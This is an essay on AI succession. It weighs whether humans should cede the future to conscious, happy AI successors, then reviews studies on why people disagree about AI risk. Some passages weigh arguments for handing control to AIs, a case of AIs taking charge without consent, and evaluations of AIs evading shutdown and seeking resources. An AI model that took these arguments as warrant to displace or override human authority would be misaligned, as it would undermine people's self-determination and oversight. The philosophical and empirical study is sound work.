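Even if everyone agreed about what AI successors would be like and which actions would produce them, some people would probably still want to stop them. To find out why, we can examine a single case with the facts held fixed.

In this case, people create AI successors and know them to be conscious, wise and happy. Every living human agrees to let them take over. Nobody kills anyone. People live long, comfortable lives but have no more children, and after about a century the last human dies content. The successors then spend billions of years on their own friendships, art and science. If people hold back instead, humans go on living fairly good lives on Earth for just as long. Everyone knows that the successors' world would contain a thousand times as much wellbeing as the human one.

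Someone who objects to this can't be worried about paperclips, deceit or suffering. They may feel loyal to humanity, or think that something irreplaceable would be lost. Others might not think it's wrong but still see no reason to do it. A supporter may find these reactions hard to understand, because the world as described has gained so much.

### The impersonal view

On the impersonal view, it doesn't matter who realises what is valuable. If joy and understanding are good, they are just as good in a machine as in a human, and a thousand times as much of them is far better, so humans should step aside.

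Sutton takes this position when he appeals to the universe's point of view. In the interview where he set out his four premises, he divided the history of the universe into stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He thought people should be proud of their part in this. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying more bluntly that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist.

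The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase for the more modest idea that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. This requires only impartiality between beings whose lives can go well or badly, whereas Sutton seems to regard the arrival of designed minds as an achievement in itself. Both ideas support the same choice in the stated case, but they would support different choices if the designed minds were miserable.

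Faggella is more demanding. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) interviewed him about the two traits of a worthy successor, which Faggella has elsewhere named as consciousness and autopoiesis. He uses "autopoiesis", which means "self-making", for the ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience. A trillion minds in unchanging bliss would lack this trait, so he would presumably reject them, while a utilitarian who adds up happiness might welcome them. People can therefore disagree about what is valuable even if they agree that it doesn't matter who realises it.

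Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what he thinks should grow. Critics suspect that maximising any such abstraction would give absurd results. For example, if value were complexity in one standard mathematical sense, random noise would be the best thing there is. Defenders answer that potentia is an open-ended flowering of many different individuals, not a quantity to maximise. This version is more attractive, but it makes it harder to say whether a particular successor has more potentia than we do.

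The cosmologist Martin Rees claims that we should step aside if AIs are conscious, according to the episode title in the notes to Faggella's podcast interview, *Martin Rees*. The notes say Rees considers humanity a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be to squander that future, not to lose our species. This is Faggella's summary, so Rees's own position may be more guarded. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) mostly made a forecast. He wrote that people disagree about how fast machines will overtake us but hardly at all about the direction. Agreement about the direction doesn't settle whether we should welcome it.

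The conditional claim needs another premise because, as Christiano noted, a being can matter morally without being a good successor. I don't owe my neighbour my house just because he is conscious. The case as stated includes the assumption that the AIs would make better use of the future, but to conclude that we should step aside, Rees also needs something like the impersonal view.

Even if each AI successor mattered exactly as much as a human, the successors' greater numbers and happiness would be enough for the supporters' argument. *Superhuman Moral Standing* goes further and considers whether some future beings might deserve priority over us, just as most philosophers think humans deserve priority over frogs.

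Supporters of succession have to explain what "better" means. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, writes that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that it is a better state than present humanity, and then questions that argument. In the stated case, succession isn't clearly better for the humans, who would have been fine anyway. Calling it better for the successors is also odd, since they would otherwise never have existed and so would have missed nothing. Supporters must hold that one world can be better than another without being better for anybody in particular. Many people find this obvious when comparing a full universe with an empty one, but much less obvious when they have to give something up for it.

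### Loyalty to humans

The best-known defence of favouring humans is the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) reconstructs Williams's argument and defends it against critics.

Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. Critics of "speciesism" think that people who favour humans must believe humans are more important in an absolute sense. Williams replied that they need only believe that human beings "matter more to us". He then asked critics to justify their own standard. Suppose a critic says that sentience or rationality counts, rather than species. If these count because we care about them, then being human counts too, because we also care about that. If they are "simply better", the critic is relying on cosmic importance, which neither side was supposed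 to accept.

He tested this by imagining aliens who are wiser and morally better than us, and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He suspected that people who judge only by such properties might end up collaborating with them. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) recounts his view that only one question would remain: "Which side are you on?" He compared resisting the aliens to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He argued that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have.

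Samuel's claim in Vox that "we're valuable to us" is close to this. But if value is always value to someone, the successors would be valuable to themselves too. *Ethical credentials of partiality* (1997), a paper on when we may favour our own, is sceptical of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that the things people care about still matter when we look at them with detachment. Samuel could share that scepticism, accepting that the successors would value their lives but denying that anyone has to add their valuing to ours and act on the total.

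But Williams's argument has a gap. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, asks why denying that humans matter more should require a cosmic point of view. A person who cares equally about all conscious beings is also judging from a human point of view. Grau more or less accepts this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience but not humanity as such, beyond pointing out that their values have no firmer foundation than his. So even if Williams is right, he has shown only that the objector in the stated case needn't be making a mistake, and not that Sutton is making one.

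The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks loyalty to humans is a prejudice like racism, since a racist can also ask which side you are on. Grau replies that the two usually differ in how people justify them. Racists tend to offer reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations. People who favour humans mostly offer no further reason, because their concern for humans is at least as basic as anything they could cite to support it. I doubt this difference settles much. Savulescu points out that racists could stop rationalising, and that would hardly make them better. Williams himself admitted that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

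Jeff McMahan, a former student of Williams, raises a more useful objection in *Bernard Williams*. He accepts that special ties give us stronger reasons to help someone, so I have more reason to help my child than a stranger. But my reason not to kill a stranger isn't much weaker than my reason not to kill my child. McMahan was writing about animals, but the distinction applies here too. In the stated case the successors don't exist yet, so loyal humans who decline to create them kill nobody. If the successors already existed and humans had to destroy them to keep the future, loyalty would be a much weaker excuse.

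McMahan also thinks that sharing a species is a very weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a writer who works at OpenAI and calls himself "an unapologetic human chauvinist" appeals to history instead of biology. He argues that humans came up out of the mud, discovered ethics and law, and built a civilisation that they now look after. This history is a richer tie than shared DNA, but AIs might partly share it. He concedes that machines which have read nearly the whole written record are heirs in some sense.

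One way to model how much loyalty it would take to refuse the successors is to give human wellbeing a weight of 1 and successor wellbeing a weight of $k$. If the successors' future holds 1000 times as much wellbeing as the human future, it is worth $1000k$ to the human future's 1, so a loyal person refuses only if $k$ is below 0.001. Someone who counted a successor's happiness at a hundredth of a human's should still step aside, because the successors' future would be worth 10. Very few people would say that a wise, conscious being counts for less than a thousandth of a person.

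Williams would presumably reject the model. People don't defend their culture by comparing its total wellbeing with the invaders', and they don't surrender when the invaders turn out to be more numerous. If loyalty works like this, a supporter can't change the objector's mind by describing how numerous or happy the successors would be.

### Attachment to what already exists

Opponents and supporters of successionism have recently argued over a thought experiment in which an engineer offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever visitors like. If visitors miss the smell or the insects, he will add more of those than the forest had. The opponent who tells the story thinks it shows what is wrong with successionist reasoning, because nobody can list everything they love about a forest, let alone about human life.

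One reader objected that a plastic forest would obviously be worse and that the opponent hadn't tried to imagine a better replacement. A better one might have redwood-sized trees, peaches and walnuts to eat, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and bears that never attack. He also pointed out that many American forests have been logged several times, so the forest people want to protect isn't the original one. He valued variety and wouldn't replace every forest, but he would gladly replace some of the poorer ones. Another reader thought the engineer was clearly right and couldn't work out what the opponent believed.

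The complaint about plastic is largely factual, since the replacement might lack something that nobody thought to list. A replacement with living redwoods and friendly bears would largely answer that complaint. A person who still wants the old forest must value that particular forest, not only what it shares with other good forests.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". Cohen, a lifelong socialist, did not extend his conservatism to injustice. He distinguished the value in a thing from the particular thing that has the value. If we care only about the value, we should swap any good thing for a slightly better one. Cohen thought we have reason to keep the good thing we have, even if that means somewhat less total value. Applied to succession, his view implies that better beings would not make up for the loss of humanity the way a better phone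 makes up for the loss of an old one.

But unlike a painting, humanity is always losing members and gaining new ones, so it's unclear what exactly we are conserving. Cohen was writing partly about his Oxford college, which outlives all its fellows. A college can admit strangers for centuries and remain the same college if they take up its way of life. But a supporter can say the same of AIs that grow up in human culture, as Hanson would.

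Cohen also accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss, which makes attachment different from Williams's loyalty. He didn't say how large the gain would have to be, so we don't know whether a thousand times as much wellbeing would be enough. Someone with Cohen's attitude might refuse successors who were 10% better than us but accept the ones in the stated case.

In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would react if we knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after our own natural death. He thought most of us would be horrified, even though our own lives would be no shorter, and that many activities, such as looking for a cancer cure that was decades away, would come to seem pointless. He also considered a world, borrowed from a novel by P. D. James, in which people can no longer have children. Nobody dies early in that world, but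 he expected much the same despair. He concluded that we depend on the existence of later people far more than we realise.

The stated case closely resembles the childless world, except that in the stated case the humans have successors. A supporter can argue that this difference is decisive, because the successors could finish our mathematics, read our novels and remember us. If they would do so, which is an outcome belief, some of Scheffler's horror should disappear. Whether this consoles people depends on whether they care mostly about their projects having a future or want *humans* to continue.

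A participant in the argument about the forest said he was no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because he expected neither to be much like him and didn't regard either as "us".

### The claims of people now alive

According to person-affecting ethics, roughly speaking, an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up one version by saying he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, beings who never exist lose nothing, so the successors' enormous wellbeing is no reason to create them.

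This removes the main argument for succession and also one of the main arguments against it, because the humans who would never be born have no complaint either. Only the interests of people now alive remain. In the stated case they live well and have agreed to everything, so their interests give no reason to object to succession and little reason to favour it. If enough of them had even a mild preference for grandchildren, that could decide the matter.

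If the takeover killed people, however, the objection would be overwhelming. A reader of Astral Codex Ten compared supporting human replacement to wanting to replace all Chinese people with robots. Hardly anybody would think it strange to shun someone who wanted that, so it shouldn't seem strange to shun someone who wants to replace everybody. This is a good argument against anyone who is relaxed about humans being wiped out, but it is weaker if people vote for the plan and then die of old age.

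Person-affecting ethics can also favour AI. If a superintelligence might cure ageing, people who will otherwise die in thirty years have a strong interest in building it soon, and on this view the risk to later generations counts for little.

Derek Parfit raised the classic difficulty for the view that a policy is wrong only if it harms someone. Large policies affect who has children together and when, so after a few generations they change who exists. A policy that leaves the people of 2300 poor and sick may therefore harm none of them, provided that their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have been born. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Creating successors with lives full of misery is a harder case, since it surely can't be fine just because they would otherwise not exist. Defenders of the view usually reply that we have reason not to create miserable lives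 but no matching reason to create happy ones. Most people seem to feel this way about having children, but it is hard to explain why only misery should count.

Once successors exist, they have claims like anyone else. Someone who opposes AI succession on person-affecting grounds could justifiably ignore a trillion possible AIs, but would have to give way to them once a company had switched them on. Whoever creates successors therefore has a lot of power over what everyone else ought to do.

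### Who may decide for everyone

Suppose we remove consent from the stated case. A company builds the successors although most people have voted against it, the successors gently take charge, and everything afterwards goes just as well. On the impersonal view, nothing important has changed. But people who care about legitimacy would now consider the takeover wrong, however good the result.

Amodei has taken this position in public. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes a November 2026 Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with him believed humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely. Anthropic disputed the report. Amodei replied in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions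 than democracy. He doubted the claim, but said that even if it were true, we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thought this applied "word for word" to government by AI. His argument nearly holds the facts fixed, since he rejects autocracy even on the assumption that it makes better decisions.

His critics apply the standard to him. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such an AI at all, and that nobody has voted for it. The writer grants that machines might become so capable that leaving humans in charge would feel like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. Even then, he sees a great difference between individuals handing over particular decisions and a few technologists permanently handing over everyone's.

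Forethought, a research organisation, has published the opposite case. It argues that we should hand control to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, because they are likely to be more virtuous than people, make better decisions, and cope better with the hard choices that very fast AI progress would force on us. These are reasons to think AIs would govern well, but they don't show that anyone has the authority to appoint them. The *Hyperdimensional* writer makes this point by saying that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen just because his neighbour has better judgement.

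However, it is hard to say how much consent would be enough. If everyone has to agree, a single person can block the plan forever. A majority vote would leave billions of people under rulers they had rejected, and it would leave out future humans and the successors themselves. Holding back also decides the matter for everyone, including those who would have liked to merge with machines. Defenders of legitimacy can reply that people can reconsider a refusal, whereas they may never be able to take back power they have handed over. That is a good reason to start with a refusal, or with a handover that people can revoke, but a weaker reason to keep refusing for a million years.

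The case without consent also may not isolate a difference in values. The *Gorgons* article argues that a truly moral alien civilisation wouldn't experiment on a moral species like ours, and would probably adopt a rule of non-interference. By the same reasoning, wise successors wouldn't seize power from people who had said no. Someone may therefore object to the takeover partly because they no longer believe the successors are wise, which is a doubt about the facts.

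Legitimacy doesn't give anyone a reason to oppose the stated case, because everyone has agreed to it. Someone who cares only about legitimacy opposes certain routes to succession, but could support succession itself.

### Changing one feature at a time

The table shows how someone who cared about only one of these values would probably react to the stated case and to four variations on it.

| Case | Impersonal value | Loyalty to humans | Attachment to what exists | Claims of the living | Legitimacy |
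|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | Welcomes it | Objects | Objects unless the gain is large enough | Roughly neutral | No objection |
| Successors aren't conscious | Objects, if value requires experience | Objects | Objects more strongly | Roughly neutral | No objection |
| No consent | Welcomes it | Objects | As in the stated case | Objects if the living lose out | Objects |
| Humans survive as dependants | Welcomes it | Divided | Objects less | Welcomes it if the living gain | No objection if people agreed |
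| Successors descend from uploaded humans | Welcomes it | Depends on whether uploads are "us" | Objects less | Depends on whether people survive uploading | No objection if people agreed |

Removing consciousness changes the most. Faggella would reject such successors, and Rees has written that a future of machines without experience would look bleak. Both would then agree with Williams and Samuel. A few supporters might still favor such successors, because they value intelligence or discovery even if nobody enjoys it. But most of the value difference between the camps would no longer affect what they wanted to do. The claims of the living don't change, since a content old person is no worse off if the beings who come afterwards feel nothing, unless that person minds.

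People who are loyal to humanity may want different things for it, but this shows only if the case is changed so that humans survive as dependants. The *Hyperdimensional* writer detests that idea and compares such humans to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it goes. According to *Obsolete*, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as a guiding vision. The humans in those novels have abundance and great personal freedom, but the AIs ultimately decide what the society values. This is close to ideal for someone who wants humans to exist and be happy, but not much better than the stated case for someone who wants humans to decide where their society goes.

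Uploading divides people in a different way. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman as saying in 2016 that a merge with AI is our best scenario and that he would love to have his brain uploaded. The article counts this as human extinction. Part of that dispute is about definitions, but anyone about to be uploaded will also want to know whether they will wake up in the computer or die and be replaced by a copy. If it is a copy, the claims of living people count against uploading, however happy the copy is. Philosophers disagree about whether this question has a factual answer.

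### Whether these differences would survive reflection

The table lists first reactions. People might change their minds if they thought for years, heard every argument and lived alongside some of the successors.

Moral realists hold that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. If so, Sutton and Williams can't both be right about whether humans ought to step aside, and a person can be as wrong about how to rank worlds as about the age of the Earth. Sutton and Williams still disagree about values, but they also disagree about what is true. The fixed-facts test therefore has to leave moral truths out of the facts it stipulates. Otherwise, stipulating all the facts would settle the disagreement.

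If moral realism is true, there are moral facts to find, but people still need a way to find them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, while support was split fairly evenly between the main theories of what makes acts right. A realist can answer that philosophers still disagree because ethics is young, or that minds wiser than ours could make faster progress, which is part of the appeal of handing decisions to reflective AIs. But Williams's aliens also had better moral judgement than humans. If wise AIs reported that humanity should end, someone loyal to humanity would have to decide whether to treat this as a discovery or an attack.

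Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from things they already care about. If he was right, and nothing a loyal human cares about leads to stepping aside, then she has no reason to step aside and it would be wrong to call her irrational. As Grau explains, Savulescu's objections rely partly on the rival view that some reasons hold for people whatever they care about. So two people could agree about every feature of the successors and still disagree about whether humans should step aside, because they disagree about what a reason is.

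Another approach is to ask what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, as Yudkowsky does in his cosmopolitan standard. Their present difference might then disappear. A loyal opponent might make friends with several AIs and come to think of them as family, or a supporter might picture the last human funeral and find that she can't bear it.

One supporter turned this into a challenge. If you expect that in fifty years you will know an AI so kind and wise that you would rightly prefer leaving it your place in the world to having children, why not accept that conclusion today? He has a point if you can predict that the preference will be right, but we can rarely predict that much. A person who takes an addictive drug for long enough will also end up choosing it, but that doesn't make the drug good. To know whether fifty years among brilliant and charming AIs had improved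 our values or merely changed them, we would need a standard for good reflection. Supporters and opponents may well disagree about that standard for the same reasons they disagree about succession.

People who reflect well might also reach different conclusions because they started from different concerns or encountered the arguments in a different order. Christiano and the people he argued with about helping a fish made opposite predictions about how careful thought would affect concern for existing creatures, and nobody has done the thinking that would show who was right.

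Some differences may still be basic, as Stevenson allowed. Loyalty seems the best candidate, because it doesn't rest on a claim about how good humans are, so learning that something else is better doesn't undermine it. The kind of attachment Cohen describes is more flexible, and the objection from legitimacy disappears if everyone agrees. Still, if someone never gives up a value, that is poor evidence that it is basic, because they may never have examined it.

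Even basic differences in values need not lead to conflict. On the impersonal view, giving humans a thousandth of the universe to run as they like reduces the total value by only about a thousandth. That would satisfy an opponent who wants humanity to continue and govern itself, but not one who wants humans to decide what happens in the rest of the universe too.

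## What studies have found about the sources of disagreement

Imaginary cases, such as a last generation that dies content, can show how values might divide people, but not how often they do. Several researchers have studied what divides people who disagree about AI. Nearly all of this research is about risk, and most people who argue about risk agree that losing humanity would be bad. The results need care when applied to succession, where people also dispute whether that loss would be bad.

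### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and many other guests, often for two or three hours, so they have time to give reasons. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, together with the premises behind each one. They sorted the premises into five types:

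- current facts, meaning claims about what is or has been the case
- forecasts of what will happen
- causal claims about what leads to what
- evaluations of what is good or bad
- definitions of what a word covers

Current facts, forecasts and causal claims are all factual in the broad sense, and most steering and outcome beliefs are mixtures of them.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each summarised what a guest had said about AI and worked out the argument. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and settled on a final one. When an argument needed a premise that the guest hadn't stated, the models supplied it. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever managed this.

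To find out where people disagree, the models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, whether or not the two speakers had met. This made 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs and listed the conflicting premises for those pairs. They marked a conflict as a "root" if settling another conflict wouldn't make it disappear.

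Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people overstate the risks, disagreed on seven points, three of which did not depend on the others. The first was whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent. The third was whether people's history of finding countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about risks that allow no second chance. The other four, such as whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will stay obedient, all depended on the first. None of the seven was about values, since both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

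The table shows the average share of root conflicts of each type in three debates. Figures marked "about" follow from other numbers that Koçak and colleagues report.

| Type of root conflict | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | about 29.6% |
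| Definitions | about 4.1% | about 0.2% | about 10.5% |

In the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts accounted for about two-thirds of the root conflicts, and values for a ninth. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments but 19.0% of the root conflicts. The guests mostly accepted each other's facts but disagreed about what those facts would lead to.

Values and definitions matter more in the debate about whether AI companions are good for people than in the debate about existential risk. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but thought contact with real humans was preferable regardless. However, this part of the study is small. It covers 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and only about a quarter of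 the pairs contradicted each other. Values and definitions were not significantly more common among the conflicts than among the premises, so the evidence for a difference between the two debates is suggestive at best.

The dispute over succession resembles both debates. Part of it is about whether humans can control a superintelligence, which is the kind of question LeCun and Yampolskiy argued about. But whether an AI civilisation would count as a continuation of humanity, and whether its happiness would make up for the loss of ours, are more like the question of whether a chatbot can be a real friend. If so, 11.1% probably underestimates the role of values in this dispute.

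The study is also hard to apply to disagreements about succession because it pairs optimists about risk with pessimists, and a supporter of succession could be in either group. Someone who expects AI to serve humans forever and someone who wouldn't mind if it replaced them may both count as optimists, so the models would never compare the two on this topic. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues found it striking that people remain divided despite a shared interest in making AI benefit humanity, but supporters and opponents of succession may not share that interest.

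In an appendix, Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments about existential risk under a few underlying questions, one of which is whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They describe the disagreement over this question as a clash of both forecasts and evaluations. Speakers on both sides argued that biological humans are fragile, while machines can hibernate and repair themselves. Four speakers on the optimistic side concluded that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if humans died. Two on the pessimistic side concluded that machines will outlast humans and that the long-term future belongs to machines.

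These forecasts are nearly the same. If some people find them cheering and others find them bleak, they seem to disagree about what is valuable, though the optimists may also expect more of the human legacy to survive. Another speaker on the optimistic side argued that an AI that wiped us out would probably have some higher purpose, and considered this less bad than a plague that killed everything on Earth. That argument is hardly optimistic about humans, and a study of succession would need to examine arguments like it separately.

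The figure for values might also be low only because people don't mention their values. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their claims about current facts. Koçak and colleagues answer that the models recovered the unstated premises. But the models added whatever premises would make an argument coherent, and the natural premise to add to an argument about extinction is that extinction is bad. The models might attribute that premise even to a guest who privately wouldn't mind being replaced.

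Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. But the percentages also depend on how the models later identified and sorted the conflicts, which the students didn't check. The 11.1% figure is a share of conflicts, not of anyone's decision, and a decision may have no single share to measure, as with Ann and Ben.

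Koçak and colleagues have a second answer to the worry about unstated values. They note that another research team had opponents argue for weeks, which gave them plenty of time to reveal any hidden values, and that team also traced the dispute to causal beliefs and forecasts.

### Eight weeks of argument

That project took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They found the concerned participants, who were all experts, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The work appeared in *Risk Analysis* in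 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics said.

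Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups converged so little, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked the participants to look for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds about 2100.

Each question received two scores. The "value of information" measures how much the answer would change one person's belief on average. The "value of discrimination" measures how much it would change the gap between two people's beliefs.

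In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. (The numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.) The researchers compare questions about such events with an oracle that tells her whether the catastrophe will happen, and estimate that the best questions are at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

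We can check this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and one when they think the chances are even. The participant's current entropy is 0.811. After she learns the answer, it will be 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 on average, which is about 5% lower. The oracle would reduce it to zero. For a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 9%. A question has no value for someone whose estimate wouldn't change either way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, gives the example of a forecaster who would put the chance of doom at 3% whether or not a cyberattack injured or killed a hundred people.

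One of the questions whose answer would most narrow the gap was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would be reassured if they didn't. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

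A question can have a small average effect on people's estimates even if one of its answers would change someone's mind completely, because those estimates already take into account the answers people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues in its summary of the project that if a single question could be expected to greatly reduce a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

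The concerned group's cruxes tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AIs seeking power in harmful ways. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, so the sceptics would be worth asking again.

All the forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 appeared, so they are now better evidence of how people disagreed than of what will happen. The two groups disagreed far less about the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population, or human wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

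Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", which is close to asking when AI succession will happen. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical member of each group therefore expected succession, but they disagreed by about four centuries on when. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not all participants would necessarily consider it a bad outcome, and the dates don't show which of them would.

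Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups had different worldviews, and Sigal Samuel suspected much the same of the wider debate on AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

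Some readers of the institute's summary thought this went too far. One pointed out that we would need to know whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will occur, and that takes several steps. A third accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. He considered it a bad sign that the arguments about AI had failed to persuade people chosen for their record of accurate predictions.

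The project by Rosenberg and colleagues gives only weak support to the claim that values matter little in disagreements about AI. The researchers chose participants who gave different probabilities for the same event, so they were bound to find a disagreement about probabilities. Their definition of existential catastrophe also makes differences in values harder to see, because it includes a future in which humans peacefully die out and leave the world to happy AIs. Someone who welcomes that outcome and someone who opposes it could both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and the study would record no disagreement between them.

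### A survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students and published researchers in AI and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn an AI off, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

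Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to stay running and gain resources. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think the risk is overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read more about it.

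Field asked the respondents to read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed, which he attributes to firmly held worldviews. A few minutes of reading could also be too little to outweigh years in the field. Only 87 people remained by the last part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers, too few to detect a small effect.

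The result most relevant to succession is about moral status. Field asked whether some present or future AIs might have a welfare of their own that we should care about, and 57% agreed while 21% disagreed. Their answers had little to do with their other beliefs about AI. If that holds up, we can't guess from someone's fear of losing control whether they think AIs could matter morally. Opponents of succession who think AIs could matter morally, and supporters who don't, would also be less unusual than the public debate suggests.

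He also reports that support for this statement was similar across professions, but his averages vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 4.29, academics 3.29 and people in industry 3.21. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, it would surprise anyone who thinks that people worry about AI because they don't take the interests of machines seriously.

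### What people would accept

The survey question that came closest to measuring a preference about the future was when humanity should build AGI. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. Someone might answer "never" because they expect AGI to kill everyone or because they would not want even the kindest AI to succeed humanity, and the answer doesn't show which reason they had.

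A poll that asked only whether AI may replace humanity would have the same problem, since some people would picture killer robots and others their own grandchildren in digital form. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asserts that most humans want their children to inherit the future. This is very likely true today, but it would be more informative to know how many would still prefer their children to inherit it over successors they knew to be conscious and kind.

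Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented people in Britain and the United States with three possibilities: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people thought that losing the first 80% made a bigger difference than losing the rest, apparently because they focused on the deaths. But when the researchers stipulated that the survivors would go on to build a wonderful world, most people found extinction uniquely bad. The stated facts about the future changed the answer, though people's values may have stayed the same. The study didn't test whether people would find human extinction less bad if AIs went on to build a wonderful world.

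### Whether beliefs follow wishes

All these studies largely take people's beliefs at face value. If people adopt beliefs that suit their values, many of the conflicts Koçak and colleagues classified as causal or predictive could actually be disagreements about values.

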